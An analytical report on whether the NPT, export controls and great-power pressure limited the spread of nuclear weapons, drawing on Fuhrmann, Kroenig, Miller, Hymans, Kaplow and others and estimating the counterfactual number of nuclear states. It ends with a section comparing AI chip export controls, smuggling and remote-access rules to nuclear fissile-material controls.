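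The rules have worked best when a powerful government was willing to press for them. Miller notes that in the 1970s foreign suppliers proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, in each case supposedly for civil energy. The United States either stopped each sale or got stricter safeguards or other limits. France, for example, backed out of supplying a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, but by then Pakistan was already working on enrichment.

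### Does civil nuclear help lead to bombs?

Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that nuclear energy programmes offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Political scientists have since tested this idea on decades of data, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the odds. He argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one. But a government that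 already wants the option of a bomb has a good reason to sign such agreements, so interest in a bomb may explain some of the agreements, rather than the reverse.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined a much narrower kind of help, "sensitive" nuclear assistance. A state counted as receiving it only if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, states that had received such help were about eight times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as similar states that had not. Industry mattered even more, as states above a certain level of steel and electricity production were about thirty times as likely to get the bomb as those below it.

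These are multiples of a very small risk. Nine states got the bomb in the years Kroenig studied, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. He lists twelve recipients in all. Of the other nine, North Korea later got the bomb, but Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria and Libya did not.

The recipients may also have wanted a bomb more than other states did. Kroenig partly deals with this by comparing only states that had weapons programmes. Among those states, sensitive help makes a state about four times as likely to succeed, rather than eight. The effect is still large, but it comes from very few cases.

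Miller instead asked whether power reactors make a country more likely to seek a bomb. He found that 28 countries had begun building, completed or inherited power reactors without ever pursuing a bomb. From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for a country without one. The 0.17 percent figure comes from a single disputed case, Argentina.

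If reactors under construction are included, the chances are 0.51 percent with a reactor and 0.20 percent without. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, and when Miller accounted for this, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. He acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for these tests to be very powerful.

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from what they counted. Miller left out research reactors and training. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power station. It could easily be true that research reactors helped some countries towards a bomb, as one did in India, while power stations made little difference.

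The studies disagree about nuclear power itself. Fuhrmann found that nuclear power agreements, analysed separately, were also linked to weapons programmes, whereas Miller found no clear link for actual power reactors. Kroenig also differs from Fuhrmann in leaving reactors and training out of his measure, because he considers them less relevant to a weapons programme.

Miller thinks the rules helped produce his result, so it doesn't support dropping them. Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies watch a country that builds nuclear power stations, and the country comes to depend on imports that sanctions could cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Without inspections and conditions on sales, power reactors might have led to more bombs.

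### Why would anyone sell the technology?

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition between suppliers weakens controls. Suppliers want a larger share of the nuclear market, so a buyer can get laxer terms by playing them off against one another. In her account, the great powers try to prevent this, but they are less successful when they are busy with their own rivalry.

Her evidence includes case studies of India, South Korea and Romania and a count of new nuclear states from 1945 to 2014. Seven states got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were mostly too hostile to cooperate and suppliers competed freely. Two more got it between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers began to cooperate on export rules, and only one between 1991 and 2014, when the United States was the only superpower. She expects the spread to speed up again as power becomes more evenly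 divided.

The count fits her theory, but it would also fit several others. The NPT and the threat of sanctions appeared at about the same time as the suppliers' rules. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, three of the first seven states, had their bombs before there was much of a nuclear market. Her case studies are therefore probably better evidence than the count.

Kroenig gives a more political explanation. He finds that states are more likely to provide sensitive help when they share an enemy with the recipient, are not much stronger than the recipient, and are less exposed to pressure from a superpower. Suppliers have often charged little or nothing. A shared enemy explains French help to Israel better than competition for sales does, since both countries saw Egypt as a threat. Competition better explains West Germany's 1975 agreement to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing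 technology along with power reactors. Export rules are more likely to work on commercial suppliers, because voluntary guidelines are unlikely to deter a government that wants a friend to have the bomb.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan used the foreign companies and middlemen that supplied Pakistan's enrichment programme to sell the same technology to other countries. Kroenig dates the sales from 1987 to 2002. Iran and North Korea bought centrifuge technology. Libya ordered equipment for a whole enrichment plant and received a weapon design. How much Pakistan's government and army knew is still disputed.

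The network got around the suppliers' rules by working partly in countries that had not adopted them. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and a company in Dubai handled shipments. Scholars including Braun and Chyba worried that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and North Korea would increasingly trade nuclear technology among themselves, which the main exporters could not stop.

The network collapsed in 2003 and early 2004. An Iranian exile group had revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, and when IAEA inspectors visited in 2003 they found centrifuges that appeared to be linked to Pakistan. In October 2003 American and British officials had the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. Libya was already negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up its programme.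 Most of the equipment went to the United States, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest for several years. That April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help others build weapons of mass destruction. Many governments have been slow to enforce these controls.

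Export controls did not stop Khan from selling enrichment technology for about fifteen years, but the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that his network slowed proliferation overall. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they came without the unwritten know-how of the engineers who had drawn them up. Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed their own took two years on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems, and Khan later said that both countries lacked the facilities, skilled staff and expertise for the job.

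The network was also easy to watch once intelligence agencies were inside it. Montgomery writes that American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and that they had tracked the parts on the BBC China all the way from the factory. What they learned about one customer helped them understand the others, and later helped with the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges.

Montgomery's argument is persuasive for Libya, which never got a plant working. North Korea learned to make its own centrifuges, probably by 2009, but its first test used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward. Iran is much harder to call a non-proliferation success, because it started from what Khan sold it and eventually became a threshold state, though it may have lost years to a poor design. Iran might have developed centrifuges without Khan, perhaps faster, but nobody can know.

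### Can a state manage without foreign help?

Export controls matter less if a state can make what it needs at home. Introducing a talk by Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) observed that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that by 2010 most of them could have built their programmes without outside help.

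Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He counted 14 countries that had developed centrifuges with few technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thinks many or most developing countries could now find such resources at home. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, suppliers were tightening their rules while those rules were becoming less useful.

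This would not have surprised an earlier generation of American officials. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. That is roughly the case for export controls, which can delay a determined state even if they cannot stop it.

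Kemp would keep the controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and other routes to fissile material, and hinder states that are bad at running research. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek a bomb, such as threats from their neighbours and the prestige of nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins writes that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or reduce demand, and doubts that Kemp's article will settle the argument.

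Kemp's own cases support his emphasis on demand, since most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. But a centrifuge programme is only one part of a weapons programme, so a country that could develop centrifuges might still have failed to build a bomb.

### Programmes that failed on their own

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if bombs had become much easier to build. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts seven weapons projects that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average.

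The second average depends on some debatable dates. Hymans counts North Korea's weak 2006 test as a failure, so he dates its first success to 2009, and he dates Pakistan's bomb to about 1990. Using 2006 for North Korea and the mid-1980s for Pakistan still gives an average of about 15 years.

Hymans thinks bad management explains most of this. Scientists and engineers do difficult work best when their superiors give them the means and then respect their professional judgement. Where state institutions are weak, a ruler can easily interfere, promote favourites or demand impossible deadlines, and the work suffers. Many of the later projects were in countries with weak institutions. Iraq, for example, spent billions of dollars on enrichment in the decade after Israel bombed its reactor, and failed with one method after another.

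McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in their reviews of Hymans's book for *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, mostly admire it but question how much management explains. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still achieved little. Iraq was short of skilled workers and had weak industry. Kampani also notes that Mao interfered more than Saddam did, yet China got its bomb. Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union had the kind of political system that Hymans expects to fail, but ran one of the fastest bomb projects in history.

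Hymans and Fuhrmann also disagree about Atoms for Peace. Hymans argues that civil nuclear help can hold back a weapons programme in a badly run country, because it gives scientists contacts abroad and a way to leave. So many had left Yugoslavia by the time President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974 that the country had little chance of building one. Fuhrmann accepts that this may have happened in Yugoslavia but struggles to think of another case. India, which had weak institutions by the same measure, clearly benefited from foreign help.

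The effects of bad management and export controls are hard to separate, because the failures began at about the time suppliers tightened their rules. Each probably also made the other more damaging. A badly run programme is less able to find substitutes for parts it can't import, so it has to keep shopping abroad, where export officials and spies may notice. Libya could not make its own centrifuges, so it was still waiting for parts when the ship BBC China was stopped.

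That combination would do little to delay a rich, well-organised country. Michael Chase, another of the reviewers, observes that if Hymans is right, the states most likely to build a bomb quickly are American allies such as Japan and South Korea. Both have advanced industries and could themselves make much of what they needed. Export controls would probably delay them far less than they delayed Libya, so the two countries' restraint depends more on politics and on their trust in American protection.

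## How many nuclear states would there have been without the treaty and the pressure?

President Kennedy's March 1963 warning of 25 nuclear states was not an estimate of what would happen without a treaty or great-power pressure, although people who think non-proliferation has worked often compare it with today's nine. Forecasts of that period also tended to run high for reasons unrelated to the treaty or the pressure.

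### What the forecasters expected

Kennedy presented his figures only as a possibility, as his words show in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He gave a range of 15 to 25 nuclear states, including the four that already had the bomb. Later writers have sometimes made the warning sound worse. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of forecasts, describes it as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Kennedy was also explaining why he still wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

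A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret memorandum on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban. It named eight states that might get the bomb within about ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more might follow, because he expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five. The former American security official Peter Lavoy, whom Robichaud quotes in Asterisk, concluded from the declassified papers that Kennedy based his warning on this memorandum.

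Eight more nuclear states would have brought the total to twelve by 1973. The actual total was six, because only two of the eight, China and Israel, had built weapons by then. India and South Africa built devices later in the 1970s, and the other four never did.

Yusuf's survey includes several more lists of likely nuclear states. They vary a great deal in length and accuracy:

| Forecast | States named | Named states that later built a bomb |
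|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 | 4 (China, India, Israel, South Africa) |
| American intelligence estimate, January 1966 | 4 | 3 (India, Pakistan, South Africa) |
| Leonard Beaton, a British scholar, 1966 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, December 1975 | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

The CIA drew up its list after India's 1974 test. Besides Pakistan and South Africa, it named Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, Iran, Egypt and Spain as having the potential and the incentives to build nuclear explosives. The agency was so pessimistic that it thought the most realistic policy was to delay new nuclear states and space them out.

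### Why the forecasts ran high

Yusuf finds that early forecasters were too pessimistic partly because they assumed that countries able to build a bomb would intend to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, concluded from countries' technology and industry that twelve could each make a few weapons within five years. Only three of the twelve ever built a bomb, and one of those, France, had already tested its first that February.

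The British politician Denis Healey, later defence minister, made the same assumption in March 1960, when he wrote that every country able to build a bomb had so far given in to the "temptation" to do so. This was already doubtful, because Canada had not built a bomb, although Beaton and his co-author John Maddox judged two years later that it had been able to since 1957.

Beaton and Maddox considered what governments wanted. Of the ten countries they assessed in 1962, they thought only China and West Germany were inclined to acquire a bomb, and they judged that West Germany was seeking an arrangement with its allies. After China's test, Beaton wrote a much gloomier book. It suggested there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, including Finland and Mexico, although China's test was little evidence of what either country wanted.

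Intent is hard to forecast, even for someone who assesses it directly. In his memorandum, McNamara rated each country's motivation to build a bomb. His ratings of high for China and moderate to high for Israel were reasonable. But he rated India's and South Africa's motivation as low or unclear, and both countries built bombs. He gave Egypt the same rating as Israel, and Egypt never came close to building one.

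Yusuf notes that every state that later built a bomb had appeared on some forecaster's list of suspects, though this is less impressive given that the lists together named dozens of countries. North Korea, the most recent state to build a bomb, is on none of the four lists in the table.

The 1966 intelligence estimate makes it especially hard to use Kennedy's figure as a baseline. More than two years before the NPT opened for signature, American intelligence expected only India to get the bomb over the next several years, with Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt further off. How much the treaty and the pressure achieved depends mainly on the forecast used for comparison, from almost nothing against this estimate to more than twenty states stopped against Beaton's.

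The forecasters also took American influence into account. A 1960 intelligence estimate assumed that European countries able to build a bomb would hold back as long as American security guarantees stayed credible. The forecasts therefore already included some of the restraint that people now try to measure by comparing them with the actual number of nuclear states.

The gap between 25 and nine is therefore weak evidence that the treaty and the pressure worked. It shows that governments wanted the bomb less, or found it harder to get, than the pessimists expected. That could be true whether these measures were very effective or made little difference.

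### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

Almost every state has joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member that has gone on to test a bomb. Sceptics argue that the treaty reflects restraint that already existed. If states that didn't want a bomb signed and states that did want one stayed out, members would behave well even if the treaty changed nobody's mind. This distortion is called a selection effect.

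CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that some members of the treaty never wanted a bomb, while others did but joined reluctantly because allies pressed them or they feared becoming outcasts. Other governments may have inherited the treaty, regretted it, and stayed because leaving would reveal too much about their plans. The treaty restrains only governments that want a bomb, but every government has a reason to pretend it doesn't want one, so outsiders can't easily tell which members the treaty is restraining.

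Governments choose whether to join the treaty, so researchers cannot assign membership at random and compare members with non-members. The data are also poor, because only ten states have ever built a bomb and governments hide when their programmes begin and end. Classifying a few events differently can change a study's result.

Inspections raise the same problem as the sanctions Miller studied. If a government decides against building a secret plant because inspectors might find it, historians have no event to count.

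The treaty and the pressure also worked together, which makes it hard to divide the credit. In Taiwan, inspectors raised suspicions and the United States made the government dismantle its laboratory. The United States might have known less without the inspectors, who could only have written a report if it had not stepped in. If both were necessary, the treaty and American pressure can each be credited with stopping Taiwan, but adding their successes together would count Taiwan twice.

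The opposite mistake is possible too. If either the treaty or American pressure alone would have stopped a state, removing just one would change nothing, and each would look useless. It is therefore easier to estimate how many nuclear states there would be without either than to work out how much each contributed.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Researchers have still tried to isolate the treaty's effect statistically, and Fuhrmann and the political scientist Yonatan Lupu found 13 such studies. In six, NPT members were less likely to seek or get the bomb. The other seven had mixed results or showed no significant link.

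Their own article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tries to deal with selection. According to CSIS, they estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, treating each country and year as a separate case. They then matched cases that were very similar in this and other respects, but in which only one of the two countries was a member. If the matching is good, the two countries had similar attitudes to the bomb before the treaty made any difference.

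The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for states outside the treaty, almost six times the 1.14 percent for members.

The ratio is more informative than the percentages, which describe only the matched cases. If 6.65 percent were the yearly chance that an ordinary country would start a weapons programme, a hundred countries outside the treaty would start six or seven programmes a year. Countries actually started about a dozen in the two decades after 1960.

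The main criticism is that researchers can match states only on what they can observe. Suppose two governments have the same enemies, allies and income, but one has secretly decided against a bomb and the other to keep the option open. Only the first signs the treaty. Researchers using this method would consider them a good match and credit the treaty with a difference that was there from the start. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS regards the study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the question may be impossible to answer with this kind of data.

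Even a perfect match between members and non-members would not show how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty. A country outside the NPT in 1985 still had many neighbours that were in it, under inspection and without bombs. That probably made the country feel safer and reduced its interest in a bomb. If so, the treaty also restrained some non-members, and comparing them with members understates its effect.

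### Kaplow on why members keep their promises

In *Compliance*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, the political scientist Kaplow (2022) starts from this dependence between states and argues that each member is willing to go without a bomb only as long as others do the same.

An earlier paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014), explains the mechanism in more detail. Each state finds compliance worthwhile only if enough others comply. It can't observe others' compliance directly, so it starts with a guess based on the treaty's design, especially the strength of the inspections. It then revises the guess as violations come to light or years pass without any.

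Suppose a government thinks it is better off without a bomb if at least 90 percent of other treaty members keep their promises. At first it expects 95 percent to do so, and it complies. After several members turn out to be cheating, it lowers its estimate to 85 percent and starts its own programme. It could stop again after a long period without new cheating. Human rights treaties mostly don't work like this, because a government is not much safer when another government treats its own citizens decently.

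Kaplow tested the idea on data about nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. NPT members were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in the preceding few years. Kaplow takes this as evidence that compliance by some states encourages compliance by others, and finds the same reasoning in Japan's discussions of whether to build a bomb.

This approach largely avoids the selection problem that Fuhrmann and Lupu faced. It compares members in good years with members in bad years, so differences between members and non-members matter less. But it can't show what would happen if there were no treaty to join.

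The pattern could also arise because rivals fear each other and so cheat at about the same time, whatever they think of the treaty. Iraq and Iran, for example, were both members, fought each other for eight years and both had secret nuclear programmes. Kaplow also acknowledges that a clean record may mean either that few states are cheating or that inspectors are missing them.

If Kaplow is right, each new nuclear state would have made restraint less attractive to the rest, so the number could have grown quickly once it began to rise. Forecasters often imagined such chain reactions. Yusuf describes five that two American analysts sketched in 1977, including one running through Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Pakistan did follow India, but none of the longer chains happened. The treaty and the pressure may have prevented them, so their absence doesn't disprove the idea.

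Extending the trend of the 1950s and 1960s is not a reliable way to estimate the number of nuclear states either. In a 2024 article, Kaplow built statistical models from one period's data and tested how well they predicted proliferation in other periods. He found that the factors that lead states to seek a bomb had changed over time. A model based on the years when France and China built their bombs may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened in the 1990s, with or without a treaty.

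### Sorting states can be useful in itself

A treaty that only sorted states would still be of some use, though sceptics usually treat selection as proof that the treaty is useless. Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that counting nuclear states is too narrow a test, because neither the NPT nor the IAEA can punish anyone. Their purpose is to reveal who is cheating so that governments can respond. States that join have to let inspectors in, and refusing to join attracts suspicion.

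North Korea is their main case, although most people call it the treaty's worst failure. Inspectors exposed its violations, which led to action at the United Nations and helped bring about the 1994 freeze on its plutonium production. North Korea still got the bomb, but later than it otherwise might have. A count of nuclear states in 2026 does not reflect that delay.

Detection is useful only if other governments respond, though, and they are not always keen to. *Enforcement* (2022), another chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that a state caught breaking the rules is less likely to face costly punishment if it belongs to more of the related nuclear agreements. Membership may be a fair sign that such a state is not fully committed to a bomb, but it could also help a patient cheater avoid punishment.

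### A count of the cases

Another way to estimate the number is to go through the states that took an interest in the bomb and judge what stopped each one. The count below is this report's own estimate, and someone who knew the same histories could reasonably sort several states differently.

This counterfactual removes the NPT, inspections, export controls, sanctions, threats to abandon an ally, and attacks on nuclear plants. It keeps the American and Soviet alliances, because without them the whole Cold War would have been different. If American security guarantees disappeared as well, the number of nuclear states would probably be higher.

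Bleek's totals imply that 21 states explored or pursued a bomb and never got one. The 19 sorted here come from the wider historical literature, so they may not match Bleek's cases exactly. They exclude Iran because it has not clearly stopped, and Nazi Germany because it lost the war before it stopped.

A state counts as likely to have stopped anyway if there is good evidence that it had a reason to stop that outsiders did not create, such as cost, a change of government or a failing programme, and no clear sign that it gave in to foreign pressure. It counts as stopped by outsiders if a foreign government threatened it, blocked its supplies or attacked it, and the programme ended or shrank soon afterwards. If both descriptions fit, or the evidence is too weak, the case counts as undecided.

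| Judgement | States |
|---|---|
| Likely to have stopped anyway | Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia |
| An ally or rival chiefly stopped it | Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan |
| Can't be assigned | Algeria, Australia, Egypt, Italy, Japan, West Germany |

Several of the eight states in the first row lost the leader or the people who wanted a bomb. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, talked of an Indonesian bomb in the mid-1960s and then lost power to the army. Romania's programme ended when the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989. Yugoslavia had lost too many of its scientists to get far. Norway's early interest faded, and Switzerland never got much beyond studies.

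The five states that outsiders stopped are easier to judge, since each case involved a known threat, seizure or attack. Libya is the least certain, because its programme was also failing.

The open cases are open for different reasons. France ended its nuclear deal with West Germany and Italy, but those two countries also had NATO's nuclear protection and changing politics at home. Historians still disagree about how much American pressure affected Australia. Japan had a strong public aversion to the bomb as well as an American guarantee, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Egypt lacked money and a willing supplier. It is not clear that Algeria's government wanted a bomb.

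The treaty and the pressure stopped at least five programmes, and as many as eleven if all six open cases also depended on outsiders.

Some of those programmes would have failed to produce a bomb. About six in ten in Bleek's count succeeded. Only three in ten of the projects that Hymans dates from 1970 to 2010 did, but many of those projects faced the sanctions and export controls that this exercise removes. The next table adds the extra nuclear states to today's nine.

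| Open cases that outsiders stopped | Extra programmes | Nuclear states today if 3 in 10 succeed | If 6 in 10 succeed | If all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 or 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Three | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| All six | 11 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Six in ten seems the most reasonable rate, which gives an estimate of 12 to 16 nuclear states today, three to seven more than the actual nine.

Judging the states one by one gives about the same answer. South Korea and Taiwan had the skills to finish a bomb, and CSIS notes that in 1991 Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Syria and Libya had much weaker programmes. The five programmes that outsiders stopped would therefore have produced about three new nuclear states. Among the open cases, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Australia could have built a bomb if they had been determined to, which would bring the number of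 extra states to seven.

The range of 12 to 16 depends a fair amount on how the states are sorted. If American fuel and trade restrictions decided the outcome in Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, those three states would be sorted differently and the top of the range would rise to about 17. If Libya and Syria would have failed on their own, the bottom would fall to about 11. The open cases matter most because they account for the whole difference between 12 and 16.

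### What the count leaves out

The table's biggest omission is the states that never showed any interest in the bomb because they expected trouble if they did. Miller's work suggests that there were some after the late 1970s, but nobody can name them, so they can't be listed. The table also leaves out states that would have built a bomb only because another state did. A South Korean or Taiwanese bomb, for example, might well have led Japan to build one. With both groups included, the true number could be higher than 16.

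The count also assumes that South Africa and Ukraine would still have given up the weapons on their soil. This is fairly safe to assume for South Africa, which was about to change its form of government, but less so for Ukraine, which agreed only under pressure. Budjeryn, in *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, asks whether the NPT helped cause such decisions or merely resulted from decisions governments made for other reasons. If Ukraine had kept its warheads and managed to turn them into a working arsenal, the count would rise by one.

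The system that discourages weapons programmes may also have encouraged some, because it hands out nuclear technology through an IAEA scheme called Technical Cooperation. In a 2014 study, Kaplow and Robert Brown found that states that had received such help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek a bomb. This may be because states that already wanted one asked for more help. But if the help itself encouraged any programmes, the estimate of how many states would have gone nuclear without the treaty should be lower, since they would have lacked that encouragement.

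Even with these doubts, the estimate of three to seven extra states covers less than half of the 16-state gap between Kennedy's upper figure of 25 and the actual nine. The rest are probably states that could have built a bomb but didn't much want one, or that wanted one but would have failed.

Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan had all joined the NPT by the time outsiders stopped them, so membership alone was not enough. If the treaty restrained any state without a threat behind it, it was more likely one such as Australia or Japan, where the treaty forced a divided government to decide.

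## Does military AI have anything like fissile material or a nuclear threshold?

The controls that slowed the spread of the bomb depended on a scarce ingredient and a clear threshold. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which inspectors can weigh and exporters can withhold. Building a first bomb is also a distinct step, so other governments know what they are trying to prevent. Military AI would be much easier to govern if it had equivalents of both.

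Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that military AI has an equivalent of either fissile material or the nuclear threshold. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need physical inputs in limited supply, but they think the differences matter more. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) lists three differences: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, its value to an army rises gradually instead of all at once, and it is harder to deny others access to it.

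### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the finished model for its users. This computing power is called compute. Models and ideas are only information, but chips are made in factories and installed in buildings, so governments can count them and control their export.

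Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers, TSMC in Taiwan dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates design. The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium ore ever was. The United States failed to corner the world's uranium in the 1940s because ore turned out to be common.

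The stock of chips is also concentrated. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

AI Frontiers expects this advantage to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. So far they have struggled. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, is short of the fast memory that the chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, partly because Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's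 output.

Chips also lose relative value quickly, unlike fissile material. South Africa's highly enriched uranium is as usable now as when the country dismantled its bombs. But the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a country that can't buy new chips will have a small share of the total in a few years, even if its stock looks large today.

### How many chips get through

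The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have since gotten large numbers of these chips into China despite the restrictions.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, and adds an allowance for those nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell. Both count in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip according to their speed. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000. Combining them, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

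The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's compute, but only about 3 percent of the world's. It is roughly the amount that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that, to his regret, he now believed it was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control where its chips go afterwards.

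Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Huang said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and missing chips are not necessarily in China.

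Customs records show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison between the material that went into a plant and what is there now. But no agency is responsible for reconciling the records for chips, and a discrepancy can go unexplained for years.

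A leak of this size, a third of a country's stock, would have ruined nuclear controls, because 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough to worry inspectors. Chip controls can tolerate more leakage, because a few thousand smuggled chips make little difference to what a large country can do. But several hundred thousand are enough to supply a leading AI company, so the controls have made compute scarcer in China without making it unavailable.

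The United States has also loosened its own rules. In January 2026 it switched from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that if China received three million H200s in 2026, its own factories could not match the added computing power until at least 2028. Sellers of nuclear reactors faced the same conflict between restricting a technology and wanting customers for it.

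### Renting chips abroad

Unlike enriched uranium, AI chips can be rented and used remotely. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and for years Chinese companies did this openly, without having to bring any hardware into China.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them. The responsible agency, BIS (2026), presented it as a way to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

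The rule adds up the compute in data centres that share it over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

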